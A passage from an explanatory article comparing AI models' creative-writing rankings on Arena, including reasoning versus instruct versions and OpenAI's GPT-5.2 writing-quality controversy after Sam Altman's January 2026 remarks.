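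| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 255 | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 306 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 172 | Magistral Medium | 275 |

The mathematics and code in this training do not seem to always make fiction worse, since not all four reasoning versions rank lower. DeepSeek's ranks higher, and Qwen's is only slightly lower. Mistral's large drop could reflect how the company trained that particular model, since later training can change a model's stories in many ways.

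### The GPT-5.2 case

In January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had limited bandwidth and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, raises the possibility that progress in one domain will now come at the expense of others.

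Arena's creative-writing ranking supports the complaint but not a steady trade-off:

| Model | Released | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 71 |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 163 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | November 2025 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | December 2025 | 145 |

GPT-5.1 recovered most of what GPT-5 had lost in writing, which suggests that better reasoning and coding don't necessarily make writing worse. GPT-4.5 was also unusually large, which may have improved its prose regardless of how OpenAI divided its effort between writing and other skills.

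Another company's model makes a fixed conflict look even less likely. In Doroshenko's April 2026 ranking, compiled from many benchmarks, GPT-5.2 was 30th and Claude Opus 4.6 was 31st of 1,064 entries. For creative writing, Arena's voters ranked GPT-5.2 145th and Opus 4.6 7th. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, weeks after Altman's remarks, so a model could already match GPT-5.2's general ability and write much better fiction.

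Altman said that later GPT-5 models would hopefully write much better than GPT-4.5, and that even models built for coding should write well. Judges disagree on whether OpenAI has succeeded. Language-model judges have placed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 near the top for short fiction, but such judges often disagree with human readers. In Arena's voter rankings for creative writing, no OpenAI model was in the top 15 as of late November 2026, while Anthropic and Google had seven models each and Meta had one.
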